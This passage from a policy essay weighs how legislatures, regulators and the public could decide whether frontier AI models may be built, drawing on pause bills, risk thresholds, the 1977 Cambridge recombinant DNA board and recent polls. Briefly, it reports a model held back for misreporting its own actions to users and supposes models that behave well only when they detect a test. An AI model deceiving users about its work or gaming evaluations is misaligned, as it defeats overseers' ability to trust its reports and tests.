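If officials test a checkpoint and find that it is superintelligent, the developer has already built what the law forbids. A workable ban therefore needs a line some way below superintelligence. The bill has two such lines, a pause on work above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a ban on systems with what Roll Call quotes as "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions.

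Officials could test for some of these precursors more easily than for superintelligence, but existing models might have them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not always honest with users about what it had done. Most chatbots would be illegal if every false statement to a user counted as deception. If only deliberate deception counted, officials would need to show that a model intended to deceive, and researchers still disagree about how to do that.

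Senator Hawley's bill also defines superintelligence, based on long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to CongressDocket. A vague definition does much less harm there than in a law that sends people to prison, because under Hawley's bill officials respond to the prospect of superintelligence by preparing plans and advising Congress.

### When separate decisions are worth making

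Whether to decide by class depends on how much the models in the class differ and how well reviewers can tell them apart. Suppose a class will contain 20 models. Eighteen would each bring society a net benefit of $300 million, and two would each cause a net loss of $4 billion, but nobody knows in advance which two. Approving the whole class would leave society $2.6 billion worse off than refusing it.

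Now suppose an authority reviews every model. It catches three-quarters of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses a tenth of the good ones, and each review costs $50 million in staff and delay. On average, the good models it approves bring $4.9 billion, the harmful ones it misses cost $2 billion and the reviews cost $1 billion. Society gains about $1.9 billion, more than under either decision for the whole class.

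If reviewers caught only half of the harmful models, reviewing each model would lose society about $0.1 billion, slightly worse than refusing the whole class. This is the best argument for a pause that people who distrust current tests can make, and it would be stronger if a model behaved well only when it detected a test. If all 20 models were good, approving the class would bring $6 billion, compared with only $4.4 billion from reviewing each one.

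Class decisions have advantages that this calculation leaves out. Few such decisions are needed, so legislators can debate and vote on each in public. Developers know the answer before they spend money on a model, and it is the same for every company, which makes it harder to favour one. Industry can still lobby against a class rule, as it did successfully in New York, but it has to change a general law that journalists and voters can read. An authority that judges models one by one faces new pressure with every application, from a company that may already have paid for the training run, and much of the evidence will be too technical or too secret for outsiders to follow.

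But a class decision can have a clear purpose and still be too broad. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests more often. Officials reviewing that change on its own would probably approve it in a day.

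Classes also go out of date. The bill would let the secretary of the new department adjust the compute threshold every year. This is faster than getting approval from Congress, as Hawley's bill requires, but it would let one appointed official move hundreds of projects in or out of the class. The California report recommends that lawmakers provide a way to replace the measure itself, since changing the threshold does not help if compute no longer predicts ability.

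### A class first, then the models in it

The two approaches can be combined. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, Congress would ban or pause whole classes of models before the new department approved individual ones. Under UK nuclear law, the decision on a reactor design likewise comes before the decision on a site.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how compute, capability thresholds and risk thresholds could be used together. Compute would first be used to pick out models for closer attention. Capability thresholds would then determine when a developer needs more safeguards before going ahead. Risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be, would guide where to set the capability thresholds. The UK's nuclear regulator, for example, regards a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable,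 and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Suppose a legislature decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than one percentage point. The regulator's experts estimate that a model able to break into well-protected systems unaided would raise that chance by three points without safeguards and by half a point with strong ones. The regulator makes that ability the capability threshold and allows a model that reaches it to go ahead only with strong safeguards. The developer or the regulator then only has to establish whether a particular model has the ability and whether its safeguards are strong enough.

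This division lets politicians answer the question of value. Koessler and colleagues explain that choosing an acceptable level of risk requires weighing harms against benefits, and they consider regulators more legitimate than companies for that choice. But if the legislature lets the regulator set the one-point limit, it hands over most of the justification decision along with the technical work. The estimates of three points and half a point are also very uncertain, and developers would have a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

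Another weak point is that models can change after their class is settled or prove more capable than expected, as Astra did when OpenAI's staff were already using it. Under a combined system, somebody would have to move such a model into the stricter class immediately, and the developer would usually see the evidence first. The EU's AI Act offers a partial remedy. It lets the Commission consider measures besides compute, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a panel of scientists can alert officials to a risky model that the numerical criteria miss. But the panel can help only with models it knows about, which may not include those in internal use.

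Finally, each level may assume that the other has decided whether a particular model should be built. Legislators may approve a broad class because they expect the regulator to stop the bad models in it. The regulator may then treat that approval as proof that the models should exist, and examine only their safeguards. In the example of the 20 models, both harmful ones could pass this way if they had the best available safeguards. A statute could prevent this by requiring the regulator to refuse any model whose remaining harm outweighs its benefits, even when the class is lawful and the safeguards can't be improved.

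## Public consent: elections, polls and citizens' assemblies

A legislature that approves a class of models and a developer's chief executive who approves a training run both take risks on behalf of people who may never use the result. Voters elect the legislature but not the chief executive, and political philosophers disagree about how much authority this gives a government. Officials who want to follow public opinion also need to find out what it is.

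### What could give anyone the right to decide

*After the Revolution?* (1970), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, sets out the principle of affected interests, which holds that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Critics of frontier developers make similar arguments. An opinion article in Common Dreams points out that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about catastrophic risks, while the public bears those risks "without ever having been asked". In Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* (2023), the political theorist Elke Schwarz objects that people discuss how careful to be with AGI instead of whether they need it. She thinks power is already too concentrated for the public even to propose refusing it.

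Taken literally, Dahl's principle covers too many people. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until it is made, so applying the principle consistently would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Asking each person for consent would be even less workable, since one refusal among millions would block any model. People at risk can still have a say through a representative body, but the principle doesn't settle which body should represent them.

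Karl Popper gave a different reason to prefer elected bodies in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought it mattered less who rules than whether people can remove bad rulers without violence. Voters can remove a government that approves a harmful model, but they can't vote out the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic. Removing a government helps only if the mistake is discovered while it can still be corrected. If a model with published weights turns out to be dangerous, voters can punish the minister, but the copies stay in circulation. Popper's argument is therefore stronger for hosted models, which a new government could withdraw, than for irreversible steps.

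The main rival view is that experts judge better. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent political decisions, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. Few voters could tell whether a test of a model's hacking skills was sound. But experts are less useful as judges when they disagree. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* traced public scepticism about recombinant DNA research in 1977 partly to visible disagreement among experts. AI researchers now disagree widely about catastrophic risk. Even experts who agree on the facts have no special authority to decide how much danger a benefit is worth.

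Majorities can also decide badly, because each vote counts equally however much the voter gains or loses. Suppose a model would benefit 60 million adults by $100 each and cost another 40 million $200 each. The majority would approve it, although society would lose $2 billion overall. If the 60 million lost $100 each and the 40 million gained $200 each, the majority would block a model worth $2 billion to society. In radiation protection, dose limits guard against the first kind of mistake, but AI has no equivalent.

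The Common Dreams article warns that once the pension funds of tens of millions of American households hold Anthropic shares, those households will have a financial reason to oppose any slowdown.

### A city's verdict on recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard planned a new laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research at P3, the third of the four containment levels in the NIH guidelines. After a local weekly ran a story about the hazards, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, called public hearings.

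On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Less hazardous work continued. Time reported that Harvard and MIT agreed to the halt. It was extended twice and lasted seven months.

Science for the People, an organisation of activist scientists, complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides at the hearings. The council wanted a separate review, and the city manager, James Sullivan, chose the reviewers. Sullivan (1976) told the council that he had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of biologists because the dispute was among scientists, and he thought it would be extremely difficult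 to find a biologist without a fixed view.

He appointed nine residents instead: the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee and an environmental policy academic. None of them did laboratory research. By the end the board had eight members, and the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, chaired it.

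Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' safety committees. Its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The history *Asilomar Goes Underground* reports that they wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

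In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In Dalton's Harvard Crimson report *DNA, Eventually*, the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, and the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was about a rule that P3 laboratories use only EK2 organisms, a weakened type of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. He thought this precaution would be enough even for P4 experiments.

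Vellucci proposed a complete ban, which failed, and on 7 February the council passed the board's recommendations 9–0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added these duties to the NIH guidelines:

- Institutions had to write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff.
- Each institution's biohazards committee needed a member from the community, approved by the city.
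- P3 experiments had to use EK2 organisms or safer ones.
- Researchers had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to detect escaped organisms in their workers, including in their gut bacteria, and report unusual illnesses.

The recombinant DNA ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned any experiment that needed more containment than P3 with EK2 organisms. A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their facility. The city's current rules still forbid work at the highest containment level, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (2022).

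Cambridge's rules covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it, whereas NIH's rules applied only to institutions it funded. This mattered in 1980, when Biogen, a private company, was looking for a laboratory site. It chose Cambridge partly because the city had already debated the research, while neighbouring towns might still impose new rules. A 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 one, and Biogen helped the city write a replacement. The company accepted inspections and fees but resisted renewing its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site.

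The rules also had drawbacks. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders, feared that they would delay his research and did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. David Baltimore of MIT, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a moratorium, complained that the city forbade work that NIH allowed. Councillor Barbara Ackerman opposed a complete ban because she expected scientists to carry on "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

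The board did not fully decide whether the research was justified, because it never weighed the benefits. Its task covered only harm within the city, it considered the philosophical issues of genetic engineering outside its remit, and its members were proud of not having worried about lost grants or departing researchers. The council came closer, because it voted on a ban and could have passed it. The geneticist George Church, who was doing this research at Harvard at the time, later faulted the debate for ignoring deliberate misuse. A board on frontier AI would have to consider misuse, and some of the evidence would be too dangerous to hear in public.

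Still, eight people who did no laboratory research learned enough in about 100 hours to produce rules that scientists on both sides respected.

### Citizens' assemblies and the question they are given

Unlike the Cambridge board, a citizens' assembly has members picked by lot so that together they resemble the population. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens considered whether to keep the country's near-total ban on abortion, a question as basic as whether to build a frontier AI model. In 2017 it recommended liberalising the law, and the next year about two-thirds of voters in a referendum chose to remove the ban from the constitution.

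The best-known public consultations on AI have asked how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. OpenAI funded ten teams that year to test ways of collecting public views on the rules AI systems should follow. The participants could not decide against building the model, so in the terms of radiation protection they were helping to optimize. No government appears to have asked a citizens' assembly whether developers may build a frontier model.

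A citizens' assembly on this question would need the power to say no, or at least a promise that legislators would vote on its answer. It could then help define conditions such as the "strong public buy-in" in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Under the principle of affected interests, it would also need members from outside the developer's country.

### What people tell pollsters

Far more people have answered polls. In September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos questioned 1,277 American adults online (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Public First surveyed over 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico (Irtafax, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 2026, in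 Ukrainian). The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, ran a poll in October (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

| Poll | What people chose between | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good | 13% bad |
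| Reuters/Ipsos | Safe and responsible development matters more, or staying ahead of other countries does | 73% safe development | 23% staying ahead |
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support | 25% oppose |
| Public First, range across six countries | Pause because AI is advanced enough, or continue because stronger models could greatly benefit humanity | 45.1–50.8% pause | 30.6–39.8% continue |

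The cautious answer leads in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the question. Public First gave respondents a reason for each side, and support for a pause was near half in all six countries. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% chose a pause and 40% chose to continue. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of Republican voters supported the bill. Trump voters and Republican voters aren't identical groups, but much of the 19-point gap probably comes from the wording. Data for Progress also combined two policies in one question, so anyone who liked the ban but not the pause had to accept or reject both.

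People who want AI development to slow down may not want it to stop. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 American adults, very few wanted to end development altogether, and most thought the US needed to develop AI faster than China. Many of the 73% who preferred safety to staying ahead in the Reuters/Ipsos poll may hold the same views, since the poll didn't measure how much of the American lead they would give up. Almost a third of respondents gave no opinion on whether slowing down would be good or bad.

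People don't judge AI only by what it does for them, so someone who uses a chatbot every day can still want the government to block a stronger one. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 50% said AI was good for them personally, but 57% called it bad for society and a third saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

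The public's distrust of AI companies is clearer than its view on whether a frontier model should be built. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) describes a December 2025 Demand Progress poll of 2,257 likely voters, in which only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority. This distrust is a reason to take the decision away from developers, but it doesn't show what the public would decide. None of these polls described a particular model, its tests or its likely benefits, and respondents had minutes to think about questions that the Cambridge board considered for months.

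### A government can also choose yes

Public control would not necessarily mean fewer models. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his government would encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in" (RedState's *Trump* (2026)). He had just announced "super intelligence" as the official new name for artificial intelligence, so he meant AI in general, not only systems that outperform people at nearly everything. His reasons were that he expected AI to matter more than the Industrial Revolution and wanted the US to stay ahead of China.

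An elected president has a stronger claim to make this choice for Americans than a chief executive does, but Trump gave little justification for his decision. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports that he dismissed warnings of catastrophe by comparing them with warnings about climate change. He did not weigh the expected harm against the benefits. He promised that the Justice Department would watch AI closely, but his policy lets companies choose which models to build. In the AP-NORC poll two weeks later, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

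Those voters could not remove him in November 2026, when only Congress and state offices were on the ballot. Democrats won both chambers, and some of them took the result as a mandate to act on AI. Representative Casar called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

The evidence for such a mandate is mixed. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026)). But fewer than 1% had named the subject as their most important issue in an October poll by The New York Times and Siena, and voters in a Gallup poll ranked it tenth of 11, according to *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) from the Cato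 Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes broad regulation of AI. These figures don't contradict the exit poll, because someone who voted mainly on the cost of living could also count a data centre that raised electricity bills as a major factor.

Voters gave their most direct verdict on data centres, passing more than 30 local measures to restrict them. These ranged from zoning rules to outright bans, and 21 were in Ohio. But people can object to noise or electricity bills without having a view on whether a model should exist. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) also reports that Senator Hawley, a Republican, backed a national moratorium on data centres the day after the vote, so opposition to them, at least, crosses party lines.

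Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after supporting a federal AI department and a ban on superintelligence, according to the Iranian Mehr News Agency's *انتخابات اخیر آمریکا و آینده هوش مصنوعی* (2026). His victory is better evidence of public support for AI regulation than most election results, although Michigan's voters had many other reasons to choose him. Alex Bores, a state legislator active on AI regulation, lost a New York primary in which groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $27 million. Mehr also reports that many of these groups' advertisements did not mention AI, so it is hard to treat the races they spent money on as votes on AI policy.

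The new majority can pass a law on AI without a mandate on the issue, because its legal authority comes from winning the seats. But a sponsor who claims that voters demanded a pause is going beyond the evidence, as Trump would be if he claimed that his 2024 victory amounted to public consent for models nobody had yet designed.

### People with no vote

During the Cambridge dispute, Daniel Branton, the head of Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why anyone should talk only about Cambridge. If an organism escaped, he said, "we might as well be talking about the world". He was trying to calm local residents, but his remark is also an argument that a city should not decide alone. That argument applies more strongly to a model that anyone with an internet connection can use, including for attacks.

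The Public First poll also covered Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the UK, whose citizens supported a pause about as often as Americans did but cannot vote for the US Congress or president. Their governments can regulate what companies sell domestically, as the EU does, but this doesn't stop a training run in Texas. Before Trump's UN speech, more than 20 countries, mostly European, called for binding safeguards on frontier models, and neither the US nor China joined them (Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Trump rejected international control as a "globalist scheme".

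If foreign governments had a veto, a rival could use it to hold back American companies while its own continued, and a single government could deny everyone else a useful model. Foreigners also have an interest in models going ahead. When the US restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, people abroad lost a product they used, and they had as little say as they would have had in a decision to release a dangerous model.

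Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, an environmental treaty, a state that plans a project such as a nuclear power station must notify any country the project could significantly harm, consult its government and let its citizens comment. The state must take the comments into account, but it still makes the decision. A similar rule for frontier AI could let other countries comment on a planned training run before the developer's own government decided whether to approve it. Nearly every country could claim to be affected, so officials would have to decide how much sensitive test evidence to share and with whom. The US signed the Espoo Convention but never ratified it.
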